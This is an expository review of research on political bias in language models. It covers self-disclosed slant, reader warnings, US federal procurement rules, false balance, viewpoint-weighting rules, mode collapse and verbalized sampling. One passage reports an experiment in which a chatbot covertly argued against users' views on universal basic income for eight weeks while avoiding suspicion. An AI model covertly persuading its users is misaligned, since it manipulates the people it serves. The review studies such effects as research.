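A model generates a disclosure such as "this answer leans towards abolition" in the same way as the rest of the answer, and ordinary decoding has no separate step that measures the lean. If a system prompt tells the model to end every answer with a note on its slant, the model will usually write one whether or not it has detected any. Given Blandfort and Pawar's results, the note may well describe a typical AI assistant. "My answers may lean left" would then be right for most models on most American questions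 but wrong on a topic such as school vouchers, where most default answers in PARETO pleased conservatives more.

When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 per cent for every subject. Its measured rates varied between subjects, so these confident predictions gave no information about where it was more likely to give way. Similarly, a one-sided political answer that ends "I have tried to present this fairly" could leave the reader worse off than the same answer without that note.

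Giving a model a record of its own measured behaviour helps somewhat, raising the average correlation to 0.19. A different model given the same record reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record. Training a model on its record also improved some predictions, but it changed the model's behaviour too, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before training.

### Do readers discount a slanted answer?

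Even an accurate disclosure helps only if readers take it into account. Chatbots do have some influence on their users. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express its preferences, even when they were only looking for information. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises research from 2025 which found that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they consider chatbots less biased than human sources. Disclosing bias might restore some of that resistance.

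DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk them out of it in three exchanges, under instructions to be persuasive without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no warning. The second read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The third read that the training data of models like ChatGPT skewed towards the politics of the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning and details of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's political ties, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

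Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when readers saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 points with the warning about training data, a 23 per cent reduction in persuasion, and by 0.86 points when the material on Altman was added, a 28 per cent reduction (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). DiGiuseppe and Robison found no detectable effect from the general notice, with a difference of 0.017 standard deviations from the unwarned group (standard error 0.058). A vague disclaimer therefore seems to do very little, while a warning that names a direction of bias has a moderate effect.

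The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not they were accurate. Republicans read that the model's training data leaned left, Democrats read that the same model's data leaned right, and persuasion fell in both parties. Participants who saw the strongest warning argued back more and came away with slightly less trust in AI chatbots generally. Because the model was arguing for the consensus among economists, participants who discounted its arguments kept more of their misconceptions, so an inaccurate disclosure could lead readers to dismiss a good argument.

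*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about contested issues with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and warning them about its bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the shift. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the topics included the death penalty, and most participants described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

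The difference may come from the kind of tool. A person who accepts a suggestion puts the slanted view into their own essay, and the same suggestions had less influence when participants saw them only as static text. A chatbot's argument stays separate from the user's words and is easier to dispute. Neither study tests this explanation, and the wording of the warnings may also matter.

The evidence on readers is thin. In both studies the researchers gave the warnings, so we don't know how people would respond if the chatbot stated its own lean within an answer. Neither study tested a note of omitted views. Short experiments may also overstate the influence that disclosure could reduce. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that covertly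 argued against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without raising suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation, mainly because the subject rarely came up in normal use. Disclosure therefore matters most when a user asks about a contested issue.

### Disclosure by the developer

A developer can measure a model's answers over thousands of prompts and publish the results, so readers don't have to rely on the model's knowledge of itself. The developer can also publish the system prompt, as Anthropic does for its consumer apps. A system prompt shows what the developer asked for but not any slant the model acquired in training, so readers would need the measurements too.

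United States policy on government purchases of language models relies partly on this kind of disclosure. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

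A model that writes a speech in favour of executions because a user asked for one would therefore comply. The exception for accessible judgements seems to permit even a built-in slant, as long as users can easily find out about it. The order also requires the guidance to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The order does not define an ideological judgement, and its only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. The word "intentionally" may also exclude slant that developers did not plan.

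*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo issued by the White House budget office on 11 December 2025, requires agencies to request from every vendor an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how the product works and performed in tests), resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also request system prompts and bias evaluations if it decides that its planned use calls for them. A vendor may therefore never have to disclose its system prompt to the agency. If it does, the memo doesn't require the agency to show the prompt to the people who read the model's answers.

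Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts but need to amend old ones only where practicable.

The order and the budget office's memo were still in force in October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October called compliance mandatory and supplied contract templates. The budget office's memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it. Neither the order nor the two memos govern the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

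The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has softened its contract terms by cutting the list of principles from a clause that became mandatory on 19 October (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods on request, and the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people disagree about what that phrase covers. An unrequested recommendation to abolish the death penalty would presumably count. It is less clear whether an answer would count if it gave only the arguments for abolition but attributed each one correctly and made no recommendation.

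## When does presenting several viewpoints mislead?

An answer can describe every position accurately and still give readers a wrong idea of how much support each one has. False balance means giving two positions equal room when the evidence or expert agreement strongly favours one of them. If a user asks whether the climate is warming and a model writes one paragraph arguing yes and another arguing no, a reader who knows nothing else will reasonably conclude that scientists are divided. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists false balance as a bias in favour of the fringe view.

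The term "false balance" comes from criticism of journalism. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* recounts how critics have repeatedly attacked the BBC for pursuing balance on climate change in the name of impartiality. Most experiments on how false balance affects readers therefore use news reports, not chatbot answers.

### Effects on readers

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97 per cent. Participants who read nothing beforehand guessed 68.9 per cent on average. Those who first read a mock news article, in which some scientists presented the evidence and others rejected it, guessed 63.5 per cent. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the article had no significant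 effect on participants' own acceptance of climate change or their support for policies against it.

Plain misinformation may do more damage. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed an experiment in which some participants saw a debunked petition, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists who denied that humans are changing the climate. Those participants estimated scientific agreement at 63.1 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent in the control group, and their support for action also fell slightly.

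One remedy is to state how much support each view has, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest for models. When Cook and colleagues told participants about the 97 per cent agreement before they read the balanced article, their average guess was 86.1 per cent. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a study in which stating the expert consensus likewise reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers.

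But stating the numbers doesn't remove the effect completely. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed each of 393 Americans the exact results of a survey of economists on one of four statements. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars; 93 per cent of the economists agreed, 5 per cent were uncertain and 2 per cent disagreed. On another, about the minimum wage, 38 per cent agreed, 27 per cent were uncertain and 36 per cent disagreed. Some participants, chosen at random, also read one comment from an economist on each side.

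The paired comments made participants perceive much less agreement among economists on the two statements where agreement was strong, even though the percentages were on the same screen. The comments made little difference on the two statements that divided economists. Participants who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-agreement issues to guide government policy.

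Koehler's experiments with film reviews suggest that the conflict between the comments causes the distortion. In one experiment, participants who saw only the counts of positive, mixed and negative reviews rated the critics' agreement at 3.63 on average. Adding one very positive and one very negative excerpt lowered the rating to 2.53, while adding two typical excerpts raised it to 4.48. Readers may picture two equal camps when they see two opposing comments, or forget that someone picked the dissenter deliberately. Koehler proposes testing whether showing comments in proportion to expert opinion would reduce the distortion.

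The two studies are compatible. Cook and colleagues compared people who knew the level of agreement with people who didn't, and found that knowing it helped a great deal. Everyone in Koehler's comparison knew it, but the paired comments still misled them somewhat. A model that must mention a fringe view should therefore state the level of agreement and avoid giving that view a matching paragraph.

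Even a brief mention may make a false claim more believable. In the experiments reported in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a single repetition made sceptical claims seem truer, although at least 90 per cent of participants accepted that humans cause climate change.

### False balance in language models

Models do not seem to fall into false balance because a user sounds doubtful. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses from three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and varied how sceptical the user sounded. On climate questions, none of the models switched to two-sided answers. Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. On vaccines, however, the same model rebutted myths less firmly for sceptical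 users. These measures count certain kinds of phrase, so they only roughly indicate what a reader would take from the answers.

Older chatbots varied more in how they answered questions about conspiracy theories. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that chatbots generally responded with facts, but Grok-2 Mini also presented the theories as two-sided debates.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of them and avoided another 16.7 per cent, while GPT-4o answered 64.6 per cent directly. Whether Claude's answers were falsely balanced depends on the right. Giving equal space to both sides on whether slavery is acceptable would badly misrepresent what people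 think, but the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, on which several viewpoints seem reasonable.

Neither Cheon nor Fisher and colleagues told the models to give both sides, so their results do not show how often that instruction would cause false balance. It is the most likely way for a developer to cause false balance by accident.

### Facts, values and mixed questions

Measurements show that the climate is warming, so a response that leaves readers thinking the question is open misleads them about a fact. Presenting opposing views on whether the government should tax carbon doesn't mislead readers about the evidence, because that is a question of value. Two people could agree on everything the tax would do, and one might still support it for the sake of future generations while the other opposes it for the sake of families who can't afford higher fuel prices.

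Many questions contain both kinds of disagreement. Take "Is a carbon tax the best way to deal with climate change?" A model told to "give both sides" could reply in at least three ways:

- It could set people who think humans are warming the climate against people who deny it.
- It could set economists who think a tax is cheaper than fuel-economy rules against those who don't.
- It could set the low cost of a tax against its unfairness to people who depend on their cars.

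All three replies follow the instruction. The first is false balance, and so is the second if it gives the view of 2 per cent of economists as much space as the view of 93 per cent. Only the third balances views on a question that evidence cannot settle. A better instruction would tell the model to state well-supported facts as facts and to give several views on what to do about them.

Separating the two takes some care because expert surveys also reflect values. Another of Koehler's statements was that higher taxi prices at busy times raise consumer welfare. An economist who disagreed wrote that "efficiency is NOT the same as welfare" and called surge pricing "probably a good policy". That economist agreed with the majority about how prices work but disagreed about what counts as making people better off.

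### Four rules for choosing viewpoints

Once a model has decided to present several views, it needs a rule for how much room each one gets. Suppose a user asks whether the government should tax carbon, and the public holds four positions in these invented proportions:

- 40 per cent want the tax because it cuts emissions cheaply.
- 25 per cent prefer regulation because a tax hurts poor households.
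- 20 per cent oppose both because the costs to people today are too high.
- 15 per cent oppose both because they believe humans are not warming the climate.

| Rule | The three positions based on values | The denial that humans are warming the climate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal room | A quarter of the answer each | A quarter of the answer |
| Room in proportion to public support | 40, 25 and 20 per cent of the answer | 15 per cent of the answer |
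| Room in proportion to evidence | All included, but the rule does not rank them | Omitted, or mentioned as false |
| Approval by both sides | Whatever mix supporters and opponents of the tax approve of equally | Depends on how both sides react to it |

Giving each position equal space is the simplest rule and the easiest to distort, because the result depends on how someone counts the positions. If a model listed "the climate isn't warming" and "it is warming naturally" separately, making five positions, denial would take up two fifths of the answer.

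Giving each viewpoint space in proportion to its public support avoids this problem, because splitting a position also splits its supporters. But a false claim that 15 per cent of people believe still gets 15 per cent of the answer, and more in a country where more people believe it.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy comes closest to the evidence rule. It weights views by their prominence in reliable published sources, not by how many people hold them. This works well for the denial of human-caused warming but helps little with the other three positions, which differ over fairness and cost. A model might mistakenly devote 93 per cent of its answer to the case for a tax because 93 per cent of Koehler's economists agreed that a tax was the cheaper method. They were not agreeing that a government should adopt one.

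The evidence rule is also hard to apply consistently. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave four models a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy and had them judge encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians. DeepSeek rated 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25 per cent. When the researchers repeated the test on a sample without the definition, about 86 per cent of the ratings did not change, so the definition apparently had little effect on the models' judgements. Writing an answer differs from judging an article, but this result is a reason to doubt that adding such a policy to a system prompt would make models weigh views alike.

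PARETO's rule is that both sides must approve of a response. Stray and colleagues restricted it to value questions, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and left out factual ones, such as whether climate change is occurring. They suggest that the need to satisfy opponents would also encourage accuracy, but have not tested this. It could work where each side recognises the other's false claims. But a falsehood that both sides believed would go unnoticed, and a model might gain approval from opponents of carbon taxes by leaving out the fact that humans are warming the climate.

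One sensible approach is to apply the evidence rule to factual claims first, then use public support or mutual approval to choose among the values. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) does something related, setting separate standards for factual questions, "should" questions, questions with false premises and requests to argue a position. This requires the model to classify each question correctly. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for doing so but admit that it handles "Is climate change caused by human activity?" poorly, though this should be one of the easier cases.

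### Is neutrality possible?

All four rules require someone to make choices that favour some people over others. In the carbon example, someone decided which positions to list, which claim was false and whose opinions to count. Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible for similar reasons. A compromise such as a small tax is itself a political position, not a neutral midpoint. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject.

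*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) points out that giving every opinion an equal chance to flourish could mean violating constitutions or human rights. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and considered the second impossible. Even if a developer intends to favour nobody, an answer that millions of people read will still help some views spread.

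These arguments show that no answer is free of political choices, but not that all answers are equally partial. Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single response, a model can refuse to answer, avoid the question by giving related information, present all reasonable viewpoints or disclose its bias. Developers can design a whole system to treat all users alike or to mirror each user's own politics, or they can publish its biases. Finally, a market can include many models with different political leanings.

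The reply rebuts the claim that developers should give up on neutrality, but it doesn't settle what they should aim for. Treating all users alike and mirroring each user's politics both count as approximations of neutrality, even though they are opposites. "More neutral" therefore has a clear meaning only after someone chooses a measure, such as the gap in approval between two sides, and that choice is open to the same objection. Developers can probably do no better than state their measure and their reasons for it, so that people who disagree can see what to dispute.

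### Practical costs

The most obvious drawback of including more viewpoints is that answers get longer. Fisher and colleagues warn that such answers can overload readers and include irrelevant material for the sake of completeness. Even PARETO's short balanced answers were praised less often for clarity and conciseness than default answers were.

An instruction to give both sides in every answer can also get in the way of a legitimate request. A student who has to defend a carbon tax in a debate gains little from an answer that spends half its length arguing against it. Under the standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, writing the case as requested is neutral, and refusing to engage with the requested perspective is a failure of neutrality. That standard is reasonable as long as the student's opponent would get equally good help.

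Cutting a dispute to two sides keeps answers short but, as with the death penalty, hides the views that fit neither. In Koehler's survey, one economist's comment represented the 2 per cent who disagreed with the carbon tax statement. The economist called both a tax and fuel-economy rules "ineffective", saying climate change was too large a problem for any feasible tax to solve. A two-sided summary would group that economist with people who think there is no problem.

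## Does asking for several answers recover the range of views people hold?

Repeating a question does little to surface missing views if the model gives the same answer every time. Asking for several different answers in one prompt works better, though some of the added answers may be views that nobody holds.

### Why repeated requests return the same answer

Asking a post-trained model the same question repeatedly often produces little variety, even though decoding picks each token partly by chance. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78 per cent of its replies were 42. They also had it answer American survey questions as various people, each described by age, income, party and other traits. They repeated 100 combinations of person and question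 50 times each, and for 57 of them all 50 answers were identical.

Mode collapse is the tendency of a post-trained model to return the same few typical answers even when many others would be acceptable. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace it to the ratings that developers use in post-training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a rater may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

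One study tested whether raters favour typical responses, using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was by the probability a base model gave it. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other datasets, the preferred response was also the more typical one in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one of those datasets, so the bias is not limited to human raters.

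#### How a small bias narrows the answers

The reward is the score that post-training tries to maximise. Zhang and colleagues split the reward r for a response into three parts:

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε

Here r_true is how well the response does what the user wanted, and π_ref is the probability that the base model gives to the response, so its logarithm measures typicality. The weight α is how much raters favour typicality, and would be 0 if they had no such bias. The term ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. From the HelpSteer pairs, Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

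Training looks for the probabilities π that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z

where π* is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now put the formula for the reward into the solution. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref/β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is

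π* ∝ π_ref^γ exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common responses become more common and rare ones rarer. A small β strengthens the effect because a weak penalty lets training move the model further towards what raters prefer.

Suppose a base model gives four answers on the death penalty with the probabilities below, and all four are equally good. The r_true term is then the same for each answer and drops out. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, so we cube each probability and rescale the results to sum to 1.

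| Position | Base model | Cubed | Trained model (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish it, because courts convict innocent people | 50% | 0.125 | 80.4% |
| Keep it, because some murders deserve death | 30% | 0.027 | 17.4% |
| Keep it for terrorism alone | 15% | 0.003375 | 2.2% |
| Abolish it, because only God may take a life | 5% | 0.000125 | 0.1% |

The religious argument appears in one in 20 replies from the base model and about one in 1,200 from the trained model. This drop can happen even if no rater objects to the argument.

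The value of 3 is only illustrative. Calculating γ for a real model would require its β, and Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

Typicality bias in ratings also can't be the only cause, because much of the narrowing happens before ratings are used in training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, then to 10.8 per cent after training on preferences. Jang and colleagues also found collapse in a Mistral model whose post-training reportedly consisted of example answers, without reinforcement learning from human ratings. The people who write example answers may favour typical text too,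 but the derivation doesn't cover that stage.

### A rival account of the lost variety

Some of the variety between answers may have moved inside individual answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 434 short questions about controversial topics. The chat version's answers to a question were about twice as similar to one another, measured by shared words, but they were also eleven times as long.

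A base model asked about the death penalty five times might mention wrongful convictions in one reply, say murderers deserve death in another, and mention the cost of appeals in a third, while the other two replies are a fragment of computer code and another question. A chat model might reply every time with a paragraph containing all three arguments. Its replies would look almost identical and score lower on a measure of variety, but someone who read only one of them would see more arguments.

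Lake and colleagues found evidence for this pattern. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, they had GPT-4 judge how much of each base-model response the chat model's response covered, and how helpful the base-model response was. The base-model responses that were covered least tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, most base-model replies amounted to "yes" or "no", while the chat model far more often presented both sides. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, post-training had reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

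This account is probably right about part of the loss. But GPT-4 is also a post-trained model, and it may have rated an unusual position lower because the base model expressed it crudely. Presenting "both" sides is also a weak standard for a question on which OvertonBench found nine groups. Models newer than Llama 2 still represented well under half of the groups in that benchmark, so longer answers do not include everything that repeated sampling used to provide. Aggregation also cannot explain the survey results of Jang and colleagues, because a multiple-choice answer can express only one view.

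### Single, list and verbalized-sampling prompts

If a post-trained model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, one remedy is to write a prompt whose most typical reply contains varied answers. Zhang and colleagues compare three kinds of prompt. The single prompt asks for one answer, the list prompt asks for several, and verbalized sampling asks for several and has the model state a probability for each.

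The table applies each prompt to the four positions above. It assumes that the model has collapsed completely, so it gives the same reply every time, and that a program picks one answer from that reply to show the user.

| Prompt | The reply, every time | How the program picks | What users see over many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single: "Give an answer" | The wrongful-conviction argument | There is only one answer | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
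| List: "Give four answers" | All four positions | With equal chances | 25% each |
| Verbalized sampling: "Give four answers with their probabilities" | All four positions, marked 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 | With the stated probabilities | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% |

The general argument takes two steps. Let Z be the model's reply and Y the answer that the program picks from it. The probability of picking a particular answer y is

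P(Y = y) = Σ P(Y = y | Z = z) P(Z = z)

summed over all possible replies z. Under complete collapse, one reply has a probability of 1 and the others have 0, so the sum reduces to the chance of picking y from that one reply. For a list of k different answers, this is 1/k. For verbalized sampling, it is whatever probability the model wrote beside y. A list can therefore produce only equal shares, while verbalized sampling can reproduce any distribution, including the base model's.

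Zhang and colleagues prove that the format can represent the right probabilities, but their proof assumes that the model states them correctly. The error in the result is at most the largest error in any stated probability. Experiments are needed to show how large these errors are in practice.

A user who reads the whole reply doesn't need a program to pick one answer from it. For that user, verbalized sampling differs from a list prompt only in giving a probability with each answer, and only the selection of positions in the reply matters.

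Zhang and colleagues provide a ready-made system prompt that asks for five responses. One version tells the model to sample from the full distribution, and the other restricts it to responses with probabilities below 0.10. Lower limits produced more varied creative writing, but the restricted version would be a poor choice for a contested question because it tells the model to leave out the most common positions. In the death penalty example, only the religious argument would qualify.

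#### Gains in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues tested the prompts on poems, stories and jokes. They scored diversity as 100 per cent minus the average similarity between pairs of responses, and averaged the scores over several models.

| Task | Single prompt | List prompt | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

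Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a single prompt. Most of that gain came from asking for several answers, since the list prompt, which doesn't ask for probabilities, achieved about 60 to 90 per cent of it. Human raters noticed the additional benefit of verbalized sampling more in poems and stories than in jokes. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

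On the poem task, the preference-trained version of Tulu 3 also recovered 66.8 per cent of its base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 23.8 per cent with a single prompt. A third was still missing, although some of a base model's diversity is worth losing.

None of this shows that the extra responses to a public question would be views that people hold. Novelty can make a joke better, but a reader learns nothing about a debate from a political position that nobody holds. Zhang and colleagues run a more relevant test with 40 factual questions that each have at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state." In 100 responses per question, single prompts found 10 per cent of the correct answers, list prompts 64 per cent and verbalized sampling 67 per cent. The share of responses that were correct fell only from 100 to 96 per cent. The models could therefore supply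 many correct answers that they rarely gave when asked for just one, but it is much easier to list all the US states than all the opinions on a public question.

### Training text and public opinion

Zhang and colleagues also used the question about states to check the probabilities. When asked only to name a state, Claude Sonnet 4 answered "California" 95 per cent of the time. They then told it to list every possible answer with a probability, and averaged the results over ten trials. They compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of roughly 900 million web documents that they used as a substitute for the model's training data.

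The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the web counts was 16.16 for the single prompt, 0.44 for the list prompt and 0.12 for verbalized sampling. GPT-4.1 gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task, which seems accurate.

Even a model that matched its training text perfectly would not match a population. In the web counts, Washington comes third, ahead of Texas, although twelve states have more people than Washington. The count presumably includes mentions of the capital city and the first president. Opinions are also represented unevenly, because people who write a great deal count for more than people who write nothing, and the text also comes from other countries and earlier decades. If 20 per cent of a country's people opposed executions on religious grounds but only 5 per cent of the relevant text contained that argument, a model that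 restored its base distribution exactly would produce it in 5 per cent of its answers.

A verbalized-sampling prompt also doesn't specify whether the probabilities refer to text, to people or to the model's own replies. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes how a model told that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time can repeat that figure correctly and still not produce heads at that rate. A stated probability is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would give an answer. The prompts in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) avoid the ambiguity by requesting the distribution of opinions in a named group, such as conservative women in the United States, which researchers can check against a survey.

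#### A test on survey questions

Jang and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In one condition, they had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people and added up the answers. In the other, GPT-4o described the whole distribution of Americans' answers in a single reply.

They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for two distributions to match. In the four-position example, the trained model is 0.30 away from the base model. The error was 0.46 for the added-up answers and 0.22 for the description. A verbalized-sampling prompt did about as well as the description, with no statistically significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where the description was least accurate, its error was 0.34, against 0.49 for the added-up answers.

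This is good evidence that the model can report disagreement it would not otherwise show. But an error of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the answers are in the wrong place. The questions also came with five fixed options, so GPT-4o did not have to generate positions itself, and a model that can estimate how many Americans "somewhat agree" may still be unable to list those people's reasons. As Jang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can verify a description in advance for populations without survey data, which is where it would be most useful.

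### Arguments in newspaper debates

Asking for different answers adds viewpoints. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that even a simple prompt of this kind significantly improved the coverage of diverse values. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much is still missing when models have to come up with the arguments themselves.

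Kim and colleagues mainly used 195 debates from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series that ended in 2018. In each debate, several invited writers answered the same question in short essays. There were 1,039 essays, about five per debate. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. They used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the main argument of every essay and judge which arguments substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, these judgements agreed with those of each of two human annotators 93 per cent of the time.

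#### One essay at a time

The researchers first gave each model only the question, sampled as many essays as there were human writers, and chose one argument to represent that model. They then compared equal-sized groups of human and model arguments, counting an argument as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlapped with it. They found that 65.3 per cent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' arguments.

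The 3.4 per cent describes similarity between different companies' models, not repetition by a single model. When Claude usually made an argument, at least one of the other four models almost always made it too, so a reader would gain little by asking a second chatbot. The shared arguments were not strange, as 77 per cent of them matched an argument by at least one human writer in the same debate.

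#### Asking for diverse essays

Next, the researchers used a list prompt. They asked each model to write as many essays as there were human writers, all in one reply, and to vary the central claims and supporting arguments as widely as possible.

Uniqueness rose sharply, to 45 per cent for GPT, 53 for MiniMax, 58 for Claude, 63 for DeepSeek and 82 for Gemini, but coverage did not keep pace. Kim and colleagues grouped similar human arguments into clusters and found that a typical model covered only 50 to 55 per cent of the clusters. Claude was at the bottom of that range and Gemini at the top, so Gemini's coverage was only about 5 points higher than Claude's, although its uniqueness was 24 points higher.

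Much of the extra variety was in arguments that no human writer had made. Depending on the model, only 47.6 to 60.3 per cent of its arguments matched one a human writer had made. Combining all five models raised coverage of the human writers' arguments to 73.9 per cent, but mainly for arguments that several writers had made. The combined set included 98.1 per cent of these and 67.8 per cent of those that only one writer had made.

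In the 97 debates with two clear sides, the list prompt lowered the share of essays in favour from 56.1 to 49.6 per cent, almost exactly matching the 49.7 per cent among the human writers. But about half of the human arguments were still missing, which a developer who checked only for balance would not have noticed.

#### The cleanliness debate

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Given only the question, all five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop aiming for total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar.

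When Kim and colleagues asked for diverse essays, four of the five models added the argument that the country should do more to teach and enforce hand washing. Four also argued that social pressures in the nineteenth century created the obsession and that advertising keeps it going. Each argument matched one made by a single human writer.

Other human arguments were much harder to obtain. One writer argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings. Another argued that the rigid control of suburban life is futile because peace comes from accepting mess. A third argued that religious purification is a search for the sacred, which psychology alone cannot explain. Only one model in five produced each of these. Models also made arguments that none of the nine writers had, including that sterile habits isolate people from one another and that Americans are careful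 about hygiene in private but dangerously lax in public.

#### What invited writers can represent

The added arguments may still be valid. Some Americans almost certainly think their compatriots are careless in public places, and nine essays could easily omit that view. With only about five human essays per debate, an argument's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody makes it. The share of model arguments that match a human essay is therefore a low estimate of the share that are valid.

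The writers are also not a sample of the public. An editor who invites five people to a debate has good reason to choose people who will disagree, and five randomly chosen Americans might repeat one another far more often. The gap between 65.3 and 3.4 per cent therefore probably overstates how much more varied ordinary opinion is. The essays also can't show how common any view is, since an argument made by one writer in nine might be accepted by half the country or by almost nobody.

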